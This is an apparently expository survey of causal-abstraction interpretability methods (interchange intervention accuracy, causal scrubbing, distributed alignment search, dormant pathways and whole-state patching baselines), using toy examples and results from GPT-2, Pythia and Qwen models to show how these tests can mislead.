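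An explanation can pass interchange tests even if it includes a mechanism that the network lacks. Suppose a network adds a, b and c, and a proposed algorithm computes S = a + b and then S + c, but also stores the product of a and b in a variable P that it never uses. If P is aligned with a site that has no influence on the network's output, every test of P succeeds, because swapping P in the algorithm or the site in the network never changes the output. A check of intermediate values could expose the mistake, for example if the site held the same activation for a = 1, b = 6 as for a = 2, b = 5, even though the products are 6 and 10.

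Jenner and colleagues suggest that a preference for simpler explanations might rule out such additions, but they do not know whether it would solve the problem entirely. They conclude that an IIA of 100% does not by itself establish a causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues proved in 2021 that it establishes one only for a version of the algorithm that keeps a single intermediate variable and absorbs the others.

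Jenner had earlier proposed another definition, locally consistent abstractions, which does use explicit translation rules. It checks one step of the computation at a time and rejects invented mechanisms. But if a network averages the results of two copies of a circuit, this definition often accepts an explanation that mentions only one copy, while an interchange test would reject it.

### Swapping one variable at a time

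Early interchange tests changed one variable of the algorithm per run. Jenner and colleagues show that a false account of a network can pass such a test when the network takes a majority vote among copies of the same computation.

A simpler example of the same kind is a network that checks five times whether a digit is even and outputs the majority answer. In a false explanation of this network, the first four sites check whether the digit is even, but the fifth checks whether it is greater than 4. Without a swap, the four correct votes always decide the result, so the false algorithm gives the same output as the network. After a swap at one site, at least three votes still give the correct answer for the base input, so the outputs still match. The false explanation therefore has an IIA of 100% on single-site swaps.

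Swapping three sites at once exposes the error. Let the base be 3 and the source 2, and take sites 1, 2 and 5 from the source:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| False explanation | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Later versions of the test allow such joint swaps. The number of possible sets of variables doubles with each variable added, so researchers have to sample them. Jenner and colleagues think a fairly small sample is plausibly enough, but they are not sure how much of the benefit it keeps. Redundancy does occur in real models such as GPT-2 small, which has backup heads that hide the effect of removing the main ones.

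### An explanation that only causal scrubbing accepts

Causal scrubbing replaces an activation only with one from an input that gives the corresponding variable in the proposed algorithm the same value, then checks that the network still performs as well. It never intervenes on the algorithm itself.

Causal scrubbing can therefore pass an explanation that treats everything in the network as relevant. Jenner and colleagues describe an "algorithm" with one variable for every part of the network, each of which simply stores everything it receives. No other input gives all these variables the same values, so causal scrubbing permits no replacement that could change the network's behaviour, and the explanation passes although it explains nothing. It fails an interchange test, because for the addition network this algorithm would return the list (1, 2, 3) where the network returns 6.

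Causal scrubbing also uses more lenient scoring than an interchange test. It averages the outputs over all inputs before comparing them, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, whereas an interchange test compares each pair separately.

Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect. Suppose B sends its output to D both directly and through C. Causal scrubbing treats these as two paths with separate copies of B, and each copy can receive its activation from a different input. An ordinary interchange intervention gives B one value, which travels along both paths. Causal scrubbing can therefore reject explanations that pass every ordinary interchange test. Each method accepts some explanations that the other rejects, so having an algorithm to intervene on does not make a test stricter in every way.

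### How distributed alignment search finds a site

The tests so far assume that the researcher has already named a site for each variable. If a variable lies along an unknown direction in a vector, distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for that direction by training:

1. Write down the algorithm, choose a layer and a token, and decide how many dimensions, k, the variable should occupy.
2. Choose many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, swap the variable in the algorithm and record its answer, which becomes the training label.
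3. Start with a random rotation W. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the two activations, copy k coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate the result back.
4. Continue the base run from this new activation and adjust W to raise the probability of the label. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After training, keep W fixed and measure the IIA on new pairs.

In the notation of Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, slightly simplified, the new activation is

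ĥ = W⁻¹((I − D) W h_base + D W h_source),

where I is the identity matrix and D selects the k coordinates. For a single direction v of length 1, this becomes

ĥ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v.

The base keeps everything except its position along v, which it takes from the source.

The procedure uses the algorithm's predictions twice, as training labels in step 4 and as the standard in step 5. Testing on new pairs in step 5 guards against memorising the training pairs, but it does not show that the network itself uses the direction. A hidden MLP activation in GPT-2 small has 3,072 numbers, so even a search for one direction can adjust thousands of values. When a researcher fixes the site beforehand, a wrong guess will usually fail, whereas DAS searches for whatever makes the prediction succeed.

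### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a search can go wrong, starting with a network of three hidden units. It copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second affects the output, but is 0 on every input, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. Only the third carries the signal. Now let the base be 1 and the source 5:

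| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Swap the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last swap works for every pair of inputs, although it doesn't change h₃. The source and base differ by 4 along h₁. Because the swapped direction mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, the swap puts half of that difference into h₂, which is never active in an ordinary run. An algorithm that stores x along this direction would score an IIA of 100%.

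They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task. They trained two directions to carry the position of the repeated name, one in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the other in the residual stream after that layer. Swapping the value along either direction between "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" should make the network choose the wrong name. The test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences.

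| What they swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP's output depends on | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

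A reduction above 100% means that the network now gives the wrong name a higher logit on average. In the MLP, the trained direction removed almost half of the logit difference, while swapping the whole activation slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output also eliminated most of the effect. The MLP compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions never affect its output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

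The residual stream direction passed the same checks. It also pointed largely the same way as the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads (cosine similarity 0.78). The paper therefore presents it as a success for DAS.

Dormant pathways may also explain the mismatch between tracing and editing that Hase and colleagues reported. Makelov and colleagues show that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction in an MLP. Such an edit could work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact.

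### Is a dormant pathway an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who work on DAS, disagree with this interpretation. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they regard the MLP result as a discovery about how the network represents information and raise three main objections.

They first object to the check that removes the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output. They applied it to h₃ in the toy network, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. The part of h₃ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the check classifies h₃ as an illusion too.

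That figure depends on the length of the vector. The formula for swapping along one direction requires a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. After rescaling, the swap gives the full effect of 5, but the dormant direction then gives 5 too, because this network has only one output and the relevant parts of the two directions coincide. Without rescaling, the dormant direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the genuine one. So the check cannot identify the genuine direction in the toy network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the roles of the directions are artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges them. They argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, and swapping the whole MLP provides separate evidence.

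The second objection is that the MLP direction never passed an interchange test. It changed 4.2% of the answers as predicted, in a task the network solves 91.6% of the time, and Wu and colleagues call this a failure to find any relevant structure. They warn that a logit difference can fall by half without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In their own search, DAS reached an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and about 4% in the MLP, so the right site did score higher. Makelov and colleagues reply to this kind of criticism in their paper that several components often share a task, and that three components with the MLP direction's effect would be enough to change the answer.

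The third objection is about factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Each direction only has to make the network return one known answer, so many directions will work, and they may not work for any other fact. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

The second objection is a valid defence of IIA in the GPT-2 experiment, but the problem remains in the toy network, where the dormant route gives the predicted answer every time. A high IIA should therefore be backed by further evidence that the direction matters in ordinary runs. Swapping the whole activation is one check that takes little compute.

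### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS restricts the search to rotations, which are linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens without this restriction. An alignment map may then transform activations in any way, however complicated, provided that the transformation is reversible. They prove that every algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

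1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Every layer preserves all information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

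The argument depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If an activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can compute any variable of any algorithm from it. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. One map would match the addition network to an algorithm that adds a and b first, and another would match it to one that adds b and c first. Both would score 100%, so the scores would not favour either algorithm.

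The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every token in practice.

Their experiments show that training can find such maps, even in networks that cannot do the task. For indirect object identification, they used an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, yet non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The untrained models violate the fifth assumption, so the theorem does not cover them. On a simpler task, deciding whether two pairs of vectors are both equal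 or both unequal, the most complex maps exceeded 80% IIA on untrained networks.

The non-linear maps also erased differences between layers that linear DAS had found. In a network trained on the simpler task, the linear IIA fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are no longer accessible there. With non-linear maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

One reply is that the theorem only proves that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting, and their maps had low IIA when tested on names absent from the training data. This result supports Wu and colleagues' advice to test on different examples. Testing on new sentences with familiar names was not enough, because the maps for untrained models passed that test.

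Another reply is to allow only linear maps. As the largest Pythia model trained, linear IIA rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, so the test can't check whether they do. A linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and recommend judging each case by what one already believes about the representation.

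The result applies to searches for an alignment. If a researcher names a set of neurons in advance and swaps their activations unchanged, there is no map that could compute the algorithm in the network's place. The more freedom a map has, the weaker its score is as evidence about the network. For this reason, Arad and colleagues warned about the non-linear version of DAS that did well in their shared task.

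### When a part has more effect than the whole

Even linear DAS produces results that are hard to attribute to the network. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, it typically scores two to three times as high as swapping the entire activation at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the training objective explains most of the excess, although it would be natural to assume that DAS scores higher because it isolates a concept from other information that interferes with it.

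Let Δ be the difference between the source activation and the base activation, and let w be the gradient, which describes how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes, the effects are approximately

whole activation: w·Δ

one direction d: (w·d)(d·Δ).

If we split the activation into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole activation. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the others together move the output the opposite way.

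Their two-dimensional example has Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole activation has an effect of 1. Swapping only the direction halfway between Δ and w, about (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.207, and the perpendicular direction contributes −0.207. The effect exceeds 1 because the swap moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the two inputs do not differ. The perpendicular direction cancels that movement, so no competing concept is involved.

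With w = (0, 1), patching the whole activation has no effect, while patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the dormant pathway again, since only the first coordinate varies between inputs but the output depends entirely on the second.

How large the excess can become depends on the angle θ between the average change in the activation and the direction to which the output responds. If all input pairs share that direction, the largest possible effect, relative to the whole, is

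½(1 + 1/cos θ).

The median angle in the last activation before the output was 79.7° in tasks with two possible answers, which gives a ratio of about 3.3. A method that rewards larger effects will move towards this maximum.

DAS normally does so, because its usual training loss, cross-entropy, keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer. To test this explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss. Their alternative penalises the squared distance from the effect of replacing the whole input, so it discourages effects that are too large as well as too small. They started from the same random directions in fourteen models, with up to 32 billion parameters. At the last activation, swapping everything reproduces the source run exactly, so the correct reference is known:

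| Loss used to train DAS | Effect at the last activation |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect (medians for each model) |
| Squared error | Within 3.0% of the whole-state effect (median) |

They also tested whether the whole activation contains a second feature that works against the first. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, the two sentences differ in both the noun and its grammatical number. When they changed only the number, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded the whole activation in all 84 combinations of model and task.

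In six smaller models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, it changed the output even though swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small. Much of DAS's excess effect over the whole-activation swap passed through attention, because a trained direction can make later heads attend to the site when the real change in input would not. Holding the attention weights fixed removed 58% of the excess but only about 10% of the effect of swapping whole activations. Changing the loss also removed most of the excess.

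Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting every trained effect next to the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Whole-state patching is ordinary activation patching, and because it involves no training, it transfers only what the network computed. A larger effect than whole-state patching is not evidence that the trained direction represents a concept more cleanly. Even the residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had a larger effect than patching the whole vector (140.7% versus 123.6%).

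The score from swapping the whole residual stream is a suitable reference when the prediction is the source's own answer, as in all of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, but it isn't an upper limit for IIA in general. For example, if the algorithm swaps only the sum of two numbers and predicts 13, swapping the whole residual stream makes the model answer 18, which fails the test. A trained direction can rightly score higher on this test because it should leave the third number unchanged. The same applies to the MIB benchmark's questions about cities.

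An interchange test with a trained alignment uses the algorithm to specify what the answer should be, but it lacks a control for how much the site normally contributes to that answer. Patching the whole state provides this control.

### Activations that no input produces

A swap can also put the network in a state it would never reach on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable when researchers swap part of a vector. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Similar pairs exist for almost every shape, apart from boxes aligned with the coordinate axes.

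They found such departures with DAS, sparse autoencoders and mean-difference patching, which adds the average difference between two classes of input. Many are harmless. If later layers ignore the dimensions in which an activation is unusual, the network behaves as if the activation were normal. The harmful cases activate a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs.

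One of their examples is a small classifier with three hidden units. It assigns an input to class A if any unit is active, and to class B otherwise. On natural inputs of class A, only the first two units are ever active. Mean-difference patching changes the output from B to A on both class B inputs, as intended, but on one of them it does so only by activating the third unit. That patch produces the right answer without showing how the network normally recognises class A.

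Testing in only one context can also miss such a change. In an extended version of the example, the same patch gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, where the network would not naturally choose C. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting how far each intervention moves activations from their natural range.

The problem affects interchange interventions, activation patching and causal tracing, but in different ways:

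| Procedure | The activation at the site | The rest of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching or interchange intervention on a whole vector | Occurs naturally on the source | Comes from the base, so the combination may be unnatural |
| Interchange intervention on a direction, including DAS | May not occur on any input | Comes from the base |
| Causal tracing with noise | Occurs naturally on the clean prompt | Contains noise, so it matches no real prompt |

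Swapping the residual stream at every position of a layer avoids the problem, because everything after that layer runs as it does on the source input. DAS is the most vulnerable to this problem of these procedures, since it creates new vectors and trains them to produce a particular answer. Grant and colleagues did not test causal tracing, but on noise they cite Zhang and Nanda's findings about disrupted attention.

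It is difficult to establish whether DAS exploits hidden pathways in practice, because nobody knows the true mechanism of a large network. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted pathways in four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. These pathways are inactive on every prompt in the paper's benchmark and become active only when an intervention pushes the network beyond its natural range. Switching them off shows which successful swaps depended on them.

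DAS readily used the planted pathways. In a task about whether "he" or "she" should follow a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that", when these pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through them. Two common measures of how far a patched vector lies from natural ones did worse than guessing at identifying these cases on this task, because the misleading swaps tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

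Liu and Chen had more success with a check on later layers. They repeated the patched run while keeping each later neuron within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. If the answer depends on activity outside that range, the patch's effect shrinks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on such activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for subject-verb agreement at the final token, but only when they prevented DAS from using the directions that normally carry most of the information.

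The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that hidden pathways of this kind are uncommon in those models. However, the check can miss a pathway in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. When Liu and Chen planted such pathways in the three larger models, the check's accuracy ranged from worse than guessing to moderate. A more elaborate version helped in most cases but failed on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B.
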